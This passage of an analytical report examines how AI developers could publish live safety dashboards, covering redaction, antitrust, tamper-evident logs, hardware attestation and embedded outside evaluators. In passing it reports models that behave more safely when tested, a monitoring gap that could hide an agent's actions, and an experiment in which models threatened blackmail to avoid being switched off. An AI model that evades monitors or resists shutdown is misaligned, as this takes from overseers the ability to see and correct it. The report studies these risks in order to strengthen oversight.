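She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's methods to try them, which rarely happens in private because sharing with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast development than company staff do, could help set safety standards. They could also judge whether an evaluator investigated well or was too friendly to the company, which is hard to tell when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

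Her argument also raises a problem for dashboards. A neat tree of claims with a status beside each could make the science look more settled than it is, and a regulator might spend time checking a badly worded claim. A dashboard would be less likely to mislead if developers published the evidence on it, including results that didn't fit any claim.

The tier for vetted researchers meets only part of her concern. It would bring in outside expertise, but a company choosing the researchers can leave out its harshest critics, and a government can leave out those who criticise its own decisions. Publishing the evidence lets anyone examine it, including people nobody thought to invite.

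### What survives redaction

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything because they have limited time and companies will want to protect intellectual property. METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as hers. That may be true, but without the prompts and code, a reader can't repeat the analysis to see whether a different approach would have changed the findings.

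For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the full report with the public version. It looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed fairly small amounts of technical detail about its training methods, its filtering of training data, its internal research, and the differences between its models. METR thought the redactions were reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked all of them.

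However, readers needed some of the missing details to judge whether the report's reasoning applied to both Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. These details covered how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between an older model and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had removed. Readers then knew what kind of evidence existed, but they still had to rely on METR's opinion of it.

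In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI together. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), says METR prepared a private report for each company as well as the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. Its assurance that nothing important is missing is useful, but METR has a reason to avoid contesting too many redactions.

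The evidence in a safety case matters as well as the conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on later evidence, including its own tests. A dashboard that showed only the conclusion would have hidden the disagreement about the evidence.

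Redaction probably most weakens the first of Cotra's three benefits, because companies most want to remove the details that would let a competitor copy their training or filtering methods. Outside scientists can still assess published results and arguments, though they may lack the comparison or test needed to reach a conclusion. Redaction should interfere least with judging the evaluators, provided they explain what they saw and which of their conclusions depend on secret material.

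A dashboard could show, beside each withheld field, the reason for withholding it and a reviewer's opinion of whether the omission affects the claim. Reviewers would have to work much faster than they do now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after that cutoff. Every reading on the sample screen expires within 91 days, so reviewers would need to approve the redaction rules in advance and then spot-check how the developer applied them.

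## How would sharing affect competition between developers?

A live dashboard would continually give rivals time-stamped facts about one another, and customers might leave a company that reported bad news. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other, even for safety reasons.

### What a rival could infer

Some entries on a dashboard would reveal more than they appear to, especially in combination.

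| What a rival wants to know | What could give it away | A safer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities | Test scores for a model still in training | Whether the developer has met the safeguards required at that level |
| Training schedule | Checkpoint numbers and dates of retests | The version number, once customers can use the model |
| Safeguard methods | A detailed log of changes to the classifiers | The kind of weakness found and how to check for it |
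| Computing power | The cost of monitoring and the share of work it covers | The share covered |
| Customers | The number of flagged requests and the rate of flagging | The rate alone |

A rival could use the row on computing power to estimate how many chips a company uses for inference. If a company with OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20% reported that monitoring half of its inference took 10,000 chips, a rival could work out that the covered half used 50,000 chips and all of its inference used 100,000. Similarly, if the company reported 3,000 flagged requests a day and a flag rate of 0.01%, a rival could work out that it handled 30 million requests a day.

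OpenAI has already accepted some exposure to competitors by publishing the perplexity of its models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. The figures suggest that OpenAI's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They also show a large gain by GPT-6.2 and a further one in the next internal model. Rivals would normally have learned about that last gain only when the model was released. However, companies measure perplexity differently, so it is hard to tell exactly how far ahead OpenAI is.

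In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer would lose trade secret protection for its training schedule if it published the schedule, but would normally keep it if it gave the schedule to a regulator in confidence.

Many safety findings have little commercial value as secrets. A developer that tells its rivals about a jailbreak helps them protect their own users and loses hardly any sales. But a classifier that blocks the same attacks as rival classifiers while refusing fewer harmless questions is a better product, so its developer has a commercial reason to keep the design private. The developer could still share the attacks the classifier has to stop, which would give others most of what they need to test their own safeguards.

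### Why a developer might stay silent

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers A and B have each found a serious fault that the other may share. A company that reports its fault loses 2 points through delay and extra work. If only one company reports, customers worth 4 points move to the other, which appears safer. Each company gains 5 points from the other's report because it can fix the same fault before an accident.

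| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −6, B: 9 |
| **A stays silent** | A: 9, B: −6 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 6 points better off staying silent, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although both would get 3 if they reported. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out people the fault might harm, so it understates the case for reporting.

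*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation gives a developer a competitive advantage, mainly by reducing its legal liability. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable as well as by what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the required care, even though lacking one was common at the time. A developer that documents its precautions could more easily show that it acted reasonably. The paper also cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of governance can reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain.

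Kierans and colleagues draw their evidence from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and include no sales, insurance premiums or court results for AI developers. Aviation is a weak test of whether openness benefits a company commercially, because every manufacturer has to meet the certification rules. Kierans and colleagues say these rules enabled innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but they don't compare companies that disclosed more with those that disclosed less. Their nuclear example, a law that capped liability for accidents, shows at most that the cap helped the industry grow.

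A company could also keep excellent records for its insurer and lawyers without disclosing them live, where rivals could see them. Records of known faults can also hurt it in court. In the table, legal and financial savings would have to exceed 6 points before a company chose to report on its own. Kierans and colleagues may well be right that all developers would be better off if all of them were open, but that outcome, the top-left cell, is difficult to reach.

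### What a common duty changes

Now suppose the law requires both companies to report, and a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of 8 points, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −6, B: 1 |
| **A stays silent** | A: 1, B: −6 | A: −8, B: −8 |

The duty now makes reporting the better choice whatever the other company does, because the expected penalty exceeds the 6 points a company gains by silence. For this to hold with a fine of 20 points, the regulator would have to catch more than 30% of concealed faults. If a point were worth $1 million, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too small even if the state caught every case, unless it counted several violations in each case.

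Unequal enforcement could leave an honest company worse off than if there were no law. Suppose A still expects a penalty of 8, but B, under a weaker regulator, expects only 2. B stays silent and gets 7 instead of 3. A reports because −6 is better than −8. Without the law, both would have stayed silent and A would have had 0. A would have good reason to lobby against the duty or move its work elsewhere.

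Developers abroad may be hard to bring into a sharing scheme. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body to test frontier models from any country before release. TechCentral points out that he didn't explain how it would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to take part. A government can make reporting a condition of selling in its market, which gives it some influence over foreign companies that want customers there. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, notes that comparable international bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

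Controlling market access is less useful against open-weight models. Anyone can run a copy, so the developer has no complete log of requests and nobody can recall the model. A customer might see an unsupported claim on one company's dashboard and no dashboard for an open model, then choose the open model because it has no visible problems. A duty on all developers could still require tests before they publish the weights. That would be the time to demand the strongest evidence, since the release can't be reversed.

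In the United States, a common duty for developers is still only a proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to adopt risk frameworks, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

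OpenAI described its own version of this incentive problem in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company. According to Anews, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. The Greek technology publication Infocom adds that OpenAI had to make decisions like this without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

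The proposal has two main principles. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human capabilities, and could raise them as safeguards and human capabilities improved. Each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor what the model does.

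A dashboard would be a good place to show which developers had produced that evidence. Common thresholds would reduce the 4 points of business that a cautious company loses in the payoff table, because its rivals would have to stop at the same point. However, OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Without enforcement, the proposal does little to keep both companies cooperating.

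The choice of measurement could also favor some developers over others. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, but perplexity measures pretraining and largely misses gains from later training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. If a limit depended mainly on perplexity, a company could stay within it by shifting effort to later training, while a rival that relied on pretraining would have to stop. The other tests would therefore need their own limits.

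### Would visible progress speed up the race?

Even accurate dashboards could make developers less careful by showing them how close their rivals are. A company that thinks it is a year ahead may feel able to spend a few months on safety, but it may cut that work short if a dashboard shows that a rival is only a few weeks behind. The rival may also speed up when it sees how close it is.

Supporters of sharing could reply that companies already watch each other closely and often have to guess what their rivals are doing. Without reliable information, each company can assume that the others are racing and use that as an excuse not to slow down. It would lose that excuse if it could see its rivals keeping to an agreed limit.

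The original payoffs give a rough idea of how much this matters if "hold back" replaces "report" and each cell is the result of one month. A company that secretly races while its rival holds back gets 9 a month instead of 3. Once the rival notices, it races too, and both get 0. If the rival notices after one month, the cheater has gained 9 points, as much as it would have earned by holding back for three months. If the rival takes a year, the cheater has gained 108 points. Earning that by holding back would have taken three years, longer than most executives in this industry would wait.

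This supports disclosing restraint more than progress. A dashboard could show whether a company had stopped the affected work, which threshold it had reached and what evidence it still had to provide, while only the regulator received the exact capability scores. Rivals could then see whether companies were keeping to an agreement, but would learn less about how to overtake each other.

Anthropic provided a recent example of visible restraint. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next flagship model. He said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, so investors could react immediately. But smaller-scale research continued, and competitors would have to rely on the company's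 own account of how much it had slowed.

OpenAI published its proposal within hours. Neither that timing nor one announced delay is good evidence that one developer's visible restraint leads others to follow. The Next Web article *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety requirements exist. Amodei argues that only legislation can make every company comply.

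### What competition law allows

Competing companies are supposed to decide independently on prices, products and investment. If they exchange current, company-specific plans, each has less reason to fear what the others will do. For example, if three developers can see each other's planned release dates, each may notice that nobody is about to launch and put off its own improvements, even though they never agreed to do so.

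Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and coordinated practices whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and a private exchange of strategic data can be enough to violate it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An exchange of information can be unlawful in itself or serve as evidence of such an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint decision to slow AI development could look like a deal to restrict output or innovation. An existing law that protects some joint research and production offers only partial protection.

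Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement on cybersecurity in which American agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies considered it safer to share threat signatures and defensive measures than prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. On a dashboard, a new jailbreak resembles a threat signature, but the date on which a developer will test its next model looks much more like a strategic plan.

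Sending the data to a neutral recipient, such as a regulator, lowers the antitrust risk if rivals get back only what they need for safety. But using a middleman doesn't by itself make the exchange lawful. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that an American appeals court revived claims over shared pricing software that allegedly used non-public data and gave competitors common recommendations. A safety body that collected every developer's release plans and suggested release dates to all of them could face a similar complaint.

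Combining developers' figures lowers the risk less than it would in a larger industry, because with so few developers a company can often work out a rival's figure from the total. Delaying release works better for commercial data, since rivals can infer little about next month's launch from last quarter's testing schedule, but urgent warnings should not be delayed.

Huijts, a competition lawyer, thinks EU competition law (Article 101) leaves room for carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing. He sees more risk in coordination that limits output or protects established developers.

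### Exemption or guidance?

Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei asked for a narrow one to cover joint work on safety standards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need one for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks appear to be about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown, which may partly explain the disagreement.

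Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The proposed exemption would cover many of the urgent warnings on a dashboard, but apparently not release dates or an agreement to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

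The bill's progress is uncertain. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July and that debate had still not begun by early November. The existing law on sharing cyber threat information, which gives companies some protection from liability, expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

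Federal officials seem to prefer guidance to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, suggested that existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet with developers who have concerns. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and a company can already ask it for a letter on how it would treat a specific plan.

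In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted similarly opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended their ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. The ruling is a serious problem for a private agreement to slow down, whatever the motive. It matters less for sharing a jailbreak, which doesn't require anyone to compete less.

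Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit, reported on 21 September, which claims that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. These are allegations, but they give company lawyers a reason to be cautious even if the government approves. The safest arrangement would probably be a law that requires each developer to report separately to a regulator and lets the regulator set the thresholds, so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on them.

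### The burden on smaller developers

Ferguson's "moat" is a rule that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". Smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

Costs that don't grow with a company put small developers at the greatest disadvantage. Suppose a dashboard needs 20 specialists, each costing $300,000 a year. The total of $6 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $60 million. Much of the cost of monitoring, however, rises with use. If monitoring adds 20% to inference costs, the proportional increase is similar for small and large developers, though a small developer may pay more for chips.

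Exempting small companies is the simplest remedy. Hassabis would leave out start-ups and academic systems, and California already reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers. But an exempt company with a dangerous model could stay silent while others report, like B in the unequal table. It might be too small to draw many customers from its competitors, but a biological weapon made with its model's help would be no less harmful.

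It would be better to base the duty to report serious faults on what a model can do, and to scale the other requirements with the company's size and the number of uses it allows. A small developer that offered one model for one purpose would have fewer claims to support. The regulator could also supply the dashboard software and a standard set of tests, so a new company wouldn't have to build its own or buy them from a competitor.

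## How could outsiders know that the dashboard is accurate?

On the sample screen, a safeguard blocked 1,992 of 2,000 prohibited test requests. That figure could mislead a regulator in four ways. Someone could have changed it after the test. The developer could have run five tests and entered only the best result. The classifier could have been fitted so closely to the test requests that the blocking rate no longer tracks the risk from real attackers. Or the figure could be accurate and relevant, but too weak to show that almost any novice would take too long to get around the safeguards.

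| Failure | Remedies that can help | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data | Signatures, linked logs, attestation | Readings that were false when someone entered them |
| Selective data | Logging tests before they start, embedded evaluators, audits, whistleblowers | Tests run outside the logged system, if nobody talks |
| A measure that no longer tracks the risk | Surprise tests, comparison with real incidents | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
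| An argument that does not follow from true data | Independent reviewers, published reasoning | Mistakes that reviewers and developer share |

### Signatures and linked logs

The technical remedies rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

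The developer's software signs a reading by calculating a fingerprint of the data and combining it with a secret key. The regulator uses a matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this reading. If an intruder changes the number on its way to the regulator, the check will fail. But if a developer that holds the secret key signs a false number, the check will still pass.

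A log can also protect the order and completeness of past readings. Each new fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so the entries form a hash chain. The following toy version uses the test batches from the earlier worked example. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous fingerprint, the number of tests and the number of misses.

| Batch | Tests | Misses | Calculation | Fingerprint |
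|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 0 × 7 + 204 = 204 | 204 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 | 204 × 7 + 53 = 1,481 | 481 |
| 3 | 59 | 0 | 481 × 7 + 59 = 3,426 | 426 |

The regulator receives the last fingerprint, 426. If the developer later deletes the embarrassing second batch, the last fingerprint becomes 487 (204 × 7 + 59 = 1,487) instead of 426, and the regulator can see that someone has changed the log.

Suppose that staff ran the second batch on a separate computer and never entered it in the log. The log contains only the first and third batches, the regulator receives 487 from the start, and every later check succeeds. The regulator sees 59 tests without a miss and cannot learn about the three misses from the log.

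Real hash functions are far harder to cheat than this one, but they have the same limitation. Outsiders also need to keep copies of the fingerprints, because a developer with the only copy could delete an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. If the regulator and an evaluator each receive the latest fingerprint every hour and compare them, the developer also can't show them different logs without being caught.

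The log becomes more useful if the software makes an entry before each test begins. The entry would give the model version, the number of requests, a fingerprint of the questions and a deadline for the result. A test without a result would leave a visible gap, and the developer couldn't swap the questions afterwards. However, the developer could try tests in private first and log only those it expected to pass. Private trials are hard to rule out when measuring a blocking rate, because anyone with access to the model can type in a few dozen requests.

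### Attestation from protected hardware

Some processors have a protected area whose memory even the machine's operator can't normally read or change. A developer could run a test there and produce an attestation, a signed statement that particular software produced a particular result. This process would have five steps.

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a test program and record its fingerprint.
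2. The developer supplies the model in encrypted form, and the regulator supplies the questions in the same way. Each releases its decryption key only after checking that the protected area is running the agreed program.
3. The processor calculates the fingerprints of the program, the model and the questions, then runs the test.
4. It signs a statement of the fingerprints and the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
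5. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the fingerprints against those it expected.

This method would also solve part of the disclosure problem, because the regulator never receives the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions. It would suit automatic tests, such as tests that measure blocking rates, but not a red team that spends months on one line of attack or a panel of experts who judge whether that team was competent.

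An attestation covers only the model that the processor ran. The developer could show that customers get the same model only if the computers that serve them also produced attestations. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the model is retrained daily, so Monday's test would not cover Tuesday's system. The regulator also has to trust the chip manufacturer, and researchers have broken into protected hardware. If the test program wrongly marks a harmful answer as harmless, the processor will sign the wrong score.

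People still decide what a dashboard measures, as they do with China's automated pollution monitors, so outsiders also need someone who can see how the developer chose its tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why evaluators want such access. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, a model may have been running inside the company for months. Testing the model also doesn't show whether the company's monitors cover all its uses or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem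 behind the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic moved first with *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after the pledge. It announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

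OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Their tasks match several of the failures in the first table:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It also intends to test the monitors.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
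- Apollo will send six people for four months to assess four claims, such as that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo Research's work comes closest to checking a safety case. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims a developer has made. Each result could appear on a dashboard beside the claim it tests.

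An earlier pilot gives the best evidence that this kind of access is useful. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept many of an agent's actions out of the monitoring system. A dashboard connected to that system could have shown signed, complete and unaltered readings while missing those actions, and cryptographic checks would not have revealed the problem.

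OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary. They also couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

Government testers had the same difficulty in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI changed them and said outside testers had confirmed the result, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. A dashboard should therefore mark such a repair as "made by the developer, not independently verified" until someone else has tested it.

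### How much access is enough?

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio reports that only two of the four organisations appear able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

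Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Developers do have one serious reason for caution, since an evaluator could take proprietary information to a rival.

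Apollo's terms for publication, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better than its terms for access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. A dashboard could include that refusal beside the claim, so readers would at least know where to press for an answer.

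Lack of time also limits what outsiders can check. The two METR researchers and the Redwood researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

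NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to assess GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. At that pace, one team could complete about 13 assessments a year. The team could not check every new reading on a live dashboard, so it would do better to examine how the developer produces the readings and then test a sample.

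### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from some free computing power, though it depends on them for access to unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms, and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Some laws are moving in that direction. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits from 2028.

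AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets a standard that neither company's arrangements appear to meet. Under this standard, evaluators should not be owned by AI developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, keep editorial control, and be able to report directly to the board. They also need protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

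Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies, which seems hard to reconcile with the second of those conditions. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Goodfire has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is reassuring, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to avoid a hostile report.

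Personal ties are harder to remove. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has left to work at METR, and some White House officials consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. He is probably right, and a rule against every such tie would leave very few people who could do the work.

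Evaluators would depend less on a developer's money if every developer paid into one fund and a regulator assigned the evaluators. A developer then couldn't replace a critical team with a friendlier one. The regulator should also rotate the teams, because people who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see its problems as the staff do. OpenAI's protocol includes "cool off periods", but these don't remove the need for an evaluator that the company didn't choose.

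### Audits, surprise tests and whistleblowers

An auditor can check records without being permanently inside the company. Suppose that a dashboard draws on 5,000 records and 2% of them are false. If the auditor checks 150 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Sampling works well against widespread falsification, but a sample of 150 out of 5,000 would include a single hidden incident only 3% of the time. It also won't find an incident that nobody recorded. To look for unrecorded incidents, the auditor can compare the safety log with records that staff keep for other reasons, such as computing bills, repair tickets and logs of calls to the engineer on duty.

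Surprise tests help detect the third failure, in which a measure no longer tracks the risk. Suppose the regulator asks one team to write 600 prohibited requests, picks half at random for the developer's regular test and keeps the rest secret. Some months later, the safeguard misses 0.4% of the regular requests but 12 of the 300 secret ones, or 4%. At the regular test's rate, it would have missed only about one secret request. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the secret requests weren't systematically harder, because the regulator divided them at random. The safeguard has probably been fitted to the regular test.

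The developer should agree beforehand to be tested, so that it doesn't mistake a red team for criminals, but it must not know which requests are coming or which account will send them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants authorised testing under realistic operating conditions, and time for developers to fix findings before publication. That delay is reasonable for the public, but the regulator should see a failed test immediately. Otherwise, the dashboard will show a claim as supported while the developer knows that it isn't.

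Whistleblowers can reveal things that none of these checks would find, such as an instruction to rehearse tests off the record, but they need a way to report them without going through the company. Apollo's arrangement is weak here, because an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive discussion with the evaluators without OpenAI being told.

OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, their former colleagues may now be more hesitant to approach an evaluator. A dashboard could help by showing every employee the claims and readings that outsiders see, so that an engineer who knows a claim is false would at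 least find out that the company is making it.

### When a reading becomes a target

In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that public rankings of AI models encourage developers to choose favourable tests and train their models to pass them. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that developers can do this without any leaked questions, by training on similar ones. He concludes only that this makes scores very difficult to compare, not that it makes them meaningless.

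A dashboard would create more targets of this kind, and staff could meet some of them without entering false numbers. If it displayed how long staff take to acknowledge an alert, they could acknowledge each one within a minute and investigate it the next day. If it displayed the number of open defeaters, a manager could merge five doubts into one or close them with a weak answer.

Pairing measures makes them harder to game. The dashboard could show the time taken to acknowledge an alert next to the time until someone stopped the activity or showed that the alarm was false. It could also show the number of closed defeaters next to the share that a reviewer later reopened. The regulator could keep some measures private and change them each year. It would then lose part of the long-term trend, so it should also keep a few measures fixed.

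Models can also distort a measure without anyone at the company intending it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that they may behave more safely when they detect that they are being tested.

### True data and a bad argument

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers policymakers three questions that would catch many errors of reasoning: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and what shows that the test supports the claim? On the sample screen, the blocking rate fails the third question because it doesn't measure the time that C2.1 is about.

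People can also exaggerate danger from true data. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails and found that some threatened blackmail to avoid being switched off. The result was real, but much of the press coverage failed to mention that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the models' other options one by one. The experiment showed what the models could do under those conditions, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. A dashboard that turned such a result directly into a red status would exaggerate the danger in the same way.

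The opposite error is more likely when a developer writes the case for its own product. The developer starts with the conclusion it wants, so its staff may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Buhl and colleagues warn about this confirmation bias. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* acknowledges a version of this problem when it describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation".

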